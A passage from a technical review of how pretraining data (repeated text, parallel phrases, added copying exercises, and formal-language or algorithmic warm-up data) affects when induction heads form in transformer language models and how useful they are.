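Both patterns would appear if search became harder as the context grew, but the smaller gains at a batch size of 16 could also be explained by the benefits levelling off. The group calls its explanation only plausible and says that the later emergence at long contexts might not occur in other settings. A direct test would lengthen the context while holding repetition and the number of tokens per update constant. If the explanation is right, then beyond some context length the rule will predict earlier emergence than actually occurs.

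The contradiction is also partly due to the unit in which training is measured. Measured in tokens, induction heads appeared later in longer contexts even in natural text, consistent with the timing models, but the increase was much smaller than in associative recall. Lengthening the context 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, multiplied the number of training tokens before they appeared by about 2.5.

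### Why repetition did not clearly move the start

Findings also differ on the effect of repetition within the context. It clearly sped up learning in the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, but in the language models trained on selected chunks, it made the rise steeper and did not significantly change when the rise began.

The two studies define the moment of emergence differently. Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy on associative recall reached 5 percent, whereas Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the prefix-matching score began to rise. If emergence is measured by a threshold, a steeper rise can look like earlier emergence. For example, suppose the prefix-matching score starts to rise after 20,000 updates in two runs, then takes another 20,000 updates to reach 0.3 in one run but only 10,000 in the other. The score begins to rise at the same point in both runs, but the faster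 run reaches 0.3 after 30,000 updates instead of 40,000.

The language-model result is also too weak to rule out an earlier start. The correlation of −0.64 has the sign that the timing models predict, but with only seven runs a correlation must be close to 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The calculation excludes the run with the least repetition because no induction head formed in it. If that run is included and ranked as the latest of the eight, the correlation becomes −0.76 (p ≈ 0.03). Ranking it last is debatable, since a head that has not formed after a billion tokens may never form, but the change shows how much the conclusion depends on a single run.

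Small shifts would also have been hard to see. With a context of 64 tokens and a batch size of 16, the rise began after about 21 million tokens, when the group was saving a snapshot only every 10 million tokens. The share of chunks with a repeated pair also varied only by a factor of 2.5 across the seven runs, from 40 to 100 percent, and the group did not control the number of repeated pairs within a chunk.

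There may still be a real difference between the tasks. In associative recall, the extra copies are of the pair the network has to retrieve, so they give the right answer more of the initial attention. In selected web text, a higher share of chunks with repeated pairs mostly means that copying is useful in more training examples, though each example may be no easier to learn from. More frequent snapshots and several seeds at each level of repetition would show whether the start really stays at the same point in training. Varying the number of copies within a chunk, while keeping the share of chunks with repeated pairs constant, would test whether extra copies speed up learning in text as they do in associative recall.

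## Changing a pretraining corpus: repeated documents, parallel phrases and added copying exercises

Aoyama and colleagues chose or generated all of their models' training text, so they could control how much it repeated. Developers of language models usually start with a large mixed corpus and alter part of it by deleting duplicate documents, repeating trusted sources or adding artificial examples. Experiments on such changes are closer to ordinary pretraining but provide less evidence about induction heads, because most measure overall loss or few-shot accuracy rather than the heads themselves.

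### Passages repeated across the corpus

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, tested what happens when a small part of a corpus appears many times. They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main series, 90 percent of these tokens were unique and the other 10 percent came from a small repeated subset. They kept that share fixed and varied the size of the subset, so they could show 1 percent of the token budget 10 times, for example, or 0.01 percent 1,000 times.

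They expressed the damage as a reduction in effective model size, meaning the size of a model that does equally well after training on unique text. The damage was small when the subset appeared a few times or very many times, and surprisingly large in between. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1 percent of the data 100 times had nearly as high a loss on new text as a model with 340 million parameters.

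When documents were repeated fewer times, the worst-affected models were larger. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters did worst, performing like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, models of about a billion parameters did worst.

Hernandez and colleagues explain the peak by what the model gains from memorizing. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of roughly 2.0 nats per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of roughly 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly, but performs like the smaller model on everything else. Its average training loss is then

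$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours the exchange even though the model gets worse on new text. The harm is greatest when the model can only just memorize the subset and needs much of its capacity to do so. The model cannot memorize a large subset that appears only a few times, and memorizing a tiny one takes little capacity.

#### Damage to copying and to induction heads

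To test copying, the group gave the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and measured the loss. With 3 percent of the training tokens repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size. On ordinary new text, the same share of repeats never made models perform as if they were smaller by more than a factor of 1.15. In two-layer models trained on 50 percent repeated data, again at the most harmful number of repeats, the loss did not fall at all from one copy of the paragraph to the next.

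Prefix-matching scores fell too, though less sharply. With 3 percent repeats, they matched those of models about 1.5 times smaller on average, although one passage in the paper gives a factor of two. At higher shares of repeated data, prefix matching did not always worsen more than the overall loss, so the evidence for disproportionate damage to induction heads is weaker than the evidence for damage to copying.

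Training with repeats made some individual predictions much worse. The word "unDursleyish" appears late in the *Harry Potter* paragraph, after many instances of "Dursley". A two-layer attention-only model trained on unique text gave the token "ley" in that word a probability of 68 percent, while a model trained with repeats gave it 0.4 percent. On some other names, the second model did slightly better. The group looked for signs that the second model's induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear evidence of either.

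#### Why this repetition works against copying

If an invented surname occurs six times in a story that the model trains on once, an induction head can help predict the five mentions after the first. If the model trains on the same story 100 times, its weights can store the whole passage, including the first mention, and copying then no longer improves its predictions. Fixed labels had the same effect in the image experiments once each character had been the query often enough.

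This explains why the repeated passages stop training the head, but not why copying gets worse elsewhere. Copying still helps predict the remaining 90 percent of the tokens as much as before. Hernandez and colleagues therefore suspect that the memorized text takes up capacity that copying needs. In one two-layer model, a simpler head, which links tokens that often occur near each other, seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely. They did not measure how much capacity the memorized text takes up, and their comparisons between trained models do not show whether the induction heads formed poorly or formed well and later deteriorated.

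In the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, repeating tokens across samples sped up copying, but those tokens were paired differently in every sequence. When a document is repeated, its tokens have the same continuations each time.

The harm also outlasted pretraining. After further training on Python code, the model pretrained on repeated text did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch. It took several billion tokens to catch up with a model pretrained on unique text.

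Later research has concentrated on repeating the whole corpus, as developers do when they run out of new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares the loss after several passes with the loss expected if every token had been new. The gap grows faster than the number of repeats, and it grows more steeply for larger models and smaller corpora. Repeated tokens still help the model learn, but they also cause overfitting, which adds to the loss. This added loss keeps rising with more repeats, whereas Hernandez and colleagues saw the loss recover at very high numbers of repeats, probably because their repeated subset shrank as the repeats increased. The 2026 scaling law describes overall loss, so it cannot show whether copying still suffers more than other abilities.

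### Phrases that follow the same pattern

Repetition within a context can be approximate. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues studied pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and, later, "Infant mortality in 2013" in a medical text. Such pairs resemble the worked examples in a few-shot prompt, and the researchers suspected that language models learn from them how to use prompts.

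Searching for identical words would miss most of these pairs, so Chen and colleagues detected them by training. If two phrases follow the same pattern, learning to predict the end of one should make the end of the other easier to predict. The procedure for one pair has three steps:

1. Take a trained GPT-2 model with weights w and record the probability it gives to the last token of the later phrase.
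2. Update the weights by a single training step on the last token of the earlier phrase, which gives new weights w′.
3. Record the probability for the later phrase again.

The strength of the pair is the improvement,

$$\log p(x \mid c;\, w') - \log p(x \mid c;\, w)$$

where x is the last token of the later phrase and c is the text just before it. The model sees at most a dozen tokens of the later passage, so the earlier phrase can influence the prediction almost only through the changed weights. To save computation, the group trained on 128 earlier phrases at once. The resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with scores from separate updates.

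The researchers then replaced the last token of the later phrase in each of the highest-scoring pairs with a random token. For comparison, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. They continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on each version of the text and tested them on nine few-shot tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the input.

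Disrupting the parallel phrases reduced few-shot accuracy (measured above chance) by 51 percent on average, while random replacement reduced it by 1.5 percent. The effect of disruption was smaller in larger models. The model with 345 million parameters lost about half of its accuracy, and the two largest lost a little under 40 percent. Random replacement improved the two largest models. After direct training on the tasks, models from the two altered corpora did about equally well. Disrupting the phrases had therefore impaired the models' ability to learn a task from the prompt but not their ability to do the task.

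#### Removing a pattern or making it unreliable

The comparison is not entirely even. When a random token replaces the end of a phrase, an earlier phrase still suggests how the later one will end, but the suggestion is now wrong. In the terms used for repeated tokens, the pattern is as frequent as before but much less reliable, so training discourages the model from using it. Replacing tokens at random positions seldom changes these endings, so it does not have this effect.

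Chen and colleagues chose this method because they could not afford to train models from scratch. GPT-2 already had the ability they were studying, so they needed data that would make the model unlearn it. Their result is good evidence that few-shot learning depends on such patterns staying reliable, but it doesn't show that a new model would fail to develop the ability if its corpus lacked parallel phrases.

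In a further run, the group disrupted parallel phrases but left exact repeats intact by excluding pairs that end in the same two tokens. Few-shot accuracy still fell by 38 percent, and accuracy on the copying task fell by 82 percent. Disrupting tokens that benefit from distant context but do not belong to parallel phrases lowered accuracy by only 17.5 percent.

The drop in copying suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for exact and loose matches, so discouraging one weakens the other. Heads that also do some looser matching, like those Scherlis found in small models, would fit this explanation. But a model must also recognize from the examples that it should copy, and that step may have failed instead. Chen and colleagues did not measure any attention heads, and they only conjecture that induction heads play a role.

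### Copying exercises mixed into the text

A more direct way to encourage induction heads is to add text that a model can predict only by copying. Sabry and Belz (2025) did this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method they call Bi-Induct. Each exercise begins with 20 random tokens and a space. In the forward version, the same tokens follow in their original order, as in A B C D E – A B C D E. In the backward version, they follow in reverse, as in A B C D E – E D C B A. In a third version, each exercise is randomly forward or backward.

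Backward copying needs a different kind of head, because at the second E the model has to predict D, the token that came before E the first time. A head can do this by attending to the first E, where a previous-token head has recorded that D came before it. Sabry and Belz therefore measured attention to the earlier copy of the current token as well as to the token after that copy.

The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, with about 20 tokens per parameter and contexts of 1,024 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural passages, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size received the same number of updates and the same amount of computation with or without exercises, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

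#### Whether the heads appear earlier

Sabry and Belz measured induction heads only at the end of training, so their study does not show whether copying exercises make the heads form sooner. When they call heads "earlier", they mean that the heads are in earlier layers of the finished model. In the two smaller model sizes, the strongest induction heads were two or three layers closer to the input when the training data included exercises. In the largest size, they were closer to the input without the exercises.

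The exercises also did not strengthen induction heads at the largest size. Sabry and Belz count the heads with a positive induction score among the top-scoring heads of each layer. The best version of the exercises raised this count from 3 to 5 in the smallest models and from 7 to 8 in the middle size. At one billion parameters, the model trained on text alone had 12 such heads and higher early peaks, while the model with forward exercises had 6. The paper's general claim that the exercises reliably increase induction activity therefore holds only for the two smaller sizes.

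Adding copying exercises to more passages did not help. In trials with the smallest model, training on text alone produced two heads that scored above 0.5. Training with forward copying exercises produced three when the exercises initially preceded 25 or 50 percent of passages, but only one when they initially preceded every passage.

Backward exercises produced almost no backward-copying heads. No head scored above about 0.04 for backward copying at any size. The group does not explain why.

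#### Whether few-shot performance improves

On 14 standard benchmarks, the exercises made almost no difference. With the best version of the exercises, the smallest models scored 22.5 percent, against 22.7 for text alone. The middle size scored 23.9 against 23.6, and the largest 24.3 against 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the two smaller sizes did about equally well with and without exercises, but the largest model did clearly better without them.

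Sabry and Belz also switched off the head with the highest induction score in each layer and measured the change in accuracy on the 19 tasks. The table compares text alone with forward exercises and includes perplexity, a measure of error on new text that rises with the loss:

| Parameters | Perplexity, text alone | Perplexity, forward exercises | Change without top heads, text alone | Change without top heads, forward exercises |
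|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | −19.5% | −14.5% |

Models trained on text alone lost more accuracy at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models' few-shot performance depends on a few induction heads, while the copying exercises create additional heads that can replace one another. A head's high score does not show that the model depends on it.

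These measurements could have other explanations, though. In the smallest model trained on text alone, removing the same number of random heads raised accuracy by 17 percent, so the differences at that size are hardly reliable. At the largest size, the test removed 12 heads with a positive induction score from the text-only model but only 6 from the model with forward exercises. The text-only model may have had the larger drop simply because it lost more induction heads.

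Perplexity was worse with exercises at every model size, although the gap shrank from 18 percent to 6 percent as the models grew. Each exercise contains only about 41 tokens, so packing them tightly among the passages would have displaced around 1 percent of the text. Sabry and Belz did not take advantage of such packing. If each exercise took up a whole training sequence, about a fifth of the sequences would have contained no natural text, which could account for much of the damage. They acknowledge that displaced text may have contributed to their results.

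The number of induction heads may also be the wrong thing to aim for. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, models with a built-in copying module copied better than standard models despite having fewer induction heads. They usually concentrated induction in a single sharp head.

### Artificial data before any text

Researchers can put all the artificial data at the beginning of training instead of mixing exercises into the corpus. In an early example, *Injecting structural hints* (2023), models the size of GPT-2 learned a formal language (a set of strings defined by exact rules) before training on small amounts of English, Japanese or Basque.

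*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared several such languages as a short first stage of training before web text. The most useful one consists of brackets of many types. Every opening bracket eventually gets its closing partner, but pairs may cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. A one-billion-parameter model that began with about 30 million tokens of brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached after 1.63 billion, a saving of 33 percent. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. The model was also better at predicting the second copy of a list within a passage, a task close to copying.

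Hu and colleagues also tested a language of pure copying, in which each string is a random sequence followed by the same sequence again, as in the prefix-matching test. Training on it before text did not help at any of the lengths they tried, from about 30 to 260 million tokens. This counts against the idea that a language model most needs practice in copying at the start. They attribute the failure to the language's lack of nested structure, but did not report whether induction heads formed on these strings. If the two halves always had the same length, the model could have learned to look back a fixed distance, much like the positional shortcut that Kawata and colleagues studied.

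To test whether the bracket training left lasting structure, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. After the model had trained on text, they kept only these heads and replaced the others' output with its average. The reduced model predicted text better than one that kept a random half or one that kept only the other half. The heads that had learned brackets therefore remained important for text. The group did not measure prefix matching in these heads, so it is unclear whether they were induction heads.

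#### Token savings from simple algorithms

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried sequences produced by simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, removing its duplicates or copying it. With the best type of data for each corpus, their models reached the ordinary final loss with much less of the original data:

| Corpus | Algorithmic tokens | Share of original data still needed |
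|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 2.1 million | 55% |
| CodeParrot (documented code) | 2.1 million | 67% |
| DeepMind-Math (informal mathematics) | 10.4 million | 86% |

The ordinary runs that produced these figures used about 0.7 to 1.6 billion tokens. The benefit continued at scales of up to 1.3 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens.

The group also tested small two-layer models on associative recall, the task on which Zucchet and colleagues' transformers formed an induction head. With 30 pairs in the context, models with no preparation got 11 percent right, while models first trained on correctly nested brackets got 98 percent.

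Training on lists with duplicates removed raised accuracy to only 19 percent when the researchers transferred the whole network, but to 89 percent when they kept the attention layers and reset the rest to random values. After training on copying lists, transferring only the attention layers also outperformed transferring the whole network, by 80 percentage points. Artificial data can thus prepare the attention layers for recall, but what the other layers learn from it interferes.

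Better copying circuits probably do not explain most of the savings on ordinary text. Induction heads are attention heads, but for C4 and Wikipedia text, transferring only the feed-forward layers worked better than transferring only the attention layers. With only the feed-forward layers transferred, the models needed 42 percent of the original C4 data, compared with 55 percent when the whole network was transferred. Attention layers mattered most for code without comments.

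Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about where the benefit lies in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Their data came from grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence had its own randomly generated rule, which the model had to infer from the context, just as Edelman's group used a new Markov chain for each sequence. After training on 164 million tokens of this data, models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters learned text up to 1.6 times as fast and ended with perplexity up to 6 percent lower. This first stage helped more than one on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text.

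Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers accounted for most of the transfer. The difference from Jiang's result may come from the data. The algorithmic sequences were at most 128 tokens long, and each type followed one fixed procedure, whereas the grid sequences ran to 2,048 tokens and each required inferring a new rule. The grids therefore required more of the attention layers. These layers need not contain induction heads to be useful, though, because inferring a rule from a grid takes more than copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.

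### Changing the data as training proceeds

All the runs that begin with artificial data are curricula, because the order of the data is part of the design. Their results suggest keeping the first stage short. Hu and colleagues found that training on each helpful formal language beyond its best duration made the later text model worse. Jiang and colleagues got clear gains from 2 to 4 million tokens, but more tokens did not always help. A network that has adapted too closely to artificial data may have to unlearn some of what it learned.

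Bi-Induct gradually reduced the share of exercises, but Sabry and Belz did not compare this with a constant share, so the effect of the schedule is unknown. They also cite earlier experiments, all on artificial tasks, in which training on several in-context tasks at once shortened the plateau.

For their small models, Jiang and colleagues lengthened the artificial inputs in steps. Most types of input began with two or four tokens and grew by two whenever the model reached 99 percent accuracy, up to 20. This might help because, in the timing models, a network finds the right token more easily among fewer candidates. But the same schedule could delay induction heads in natural text, where they needed more updates to form in shorter contexts. A curriculum for text would have to begin with short passages that contain many reliable repeats, which ordinary truncation does not provide.

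### Whether earlier induction heads make a better model

There is little evidence that forming induction heads earlier improves the final model. In the experiments of Aoyama and colleagues, larger batches made the heads form earlier but did not consistently lower the final loss. The studies of added exercises and artificial data did not measure when the heads formed. Any benefit might be hard to see partly because copying seems to contribute only modestly to the average loss. In the repeated-data experiments, the model's effective size fell threefold when measured on copying, but by at most 15 percent when measured on ordinary text.

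Earlier induction heads alone are also unlikely to explain the token savings, because the savings are too large. The one-billion-parameter model of Hu and colleagues trained on about 65,000 tokens per update. With contexts of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, the rule that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to web text predicts that induction heads would begin to form after roughly 100 million tokens. Even if the brackets had supplied working heads from the first update, the heads would have appeared only about 100 million tokens earlier, but the model saved 530 million tokens. Earlier heads could explain the saving only if they also sped up much of what the model learned afterwards. That is possible, since some heads in Pythia started with high induction scores and later became function vector heads. To test this, researchers would have to make the heads form earlier without displacing text or teaching the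 model anything else, then track the heads and the loss to the end of training.
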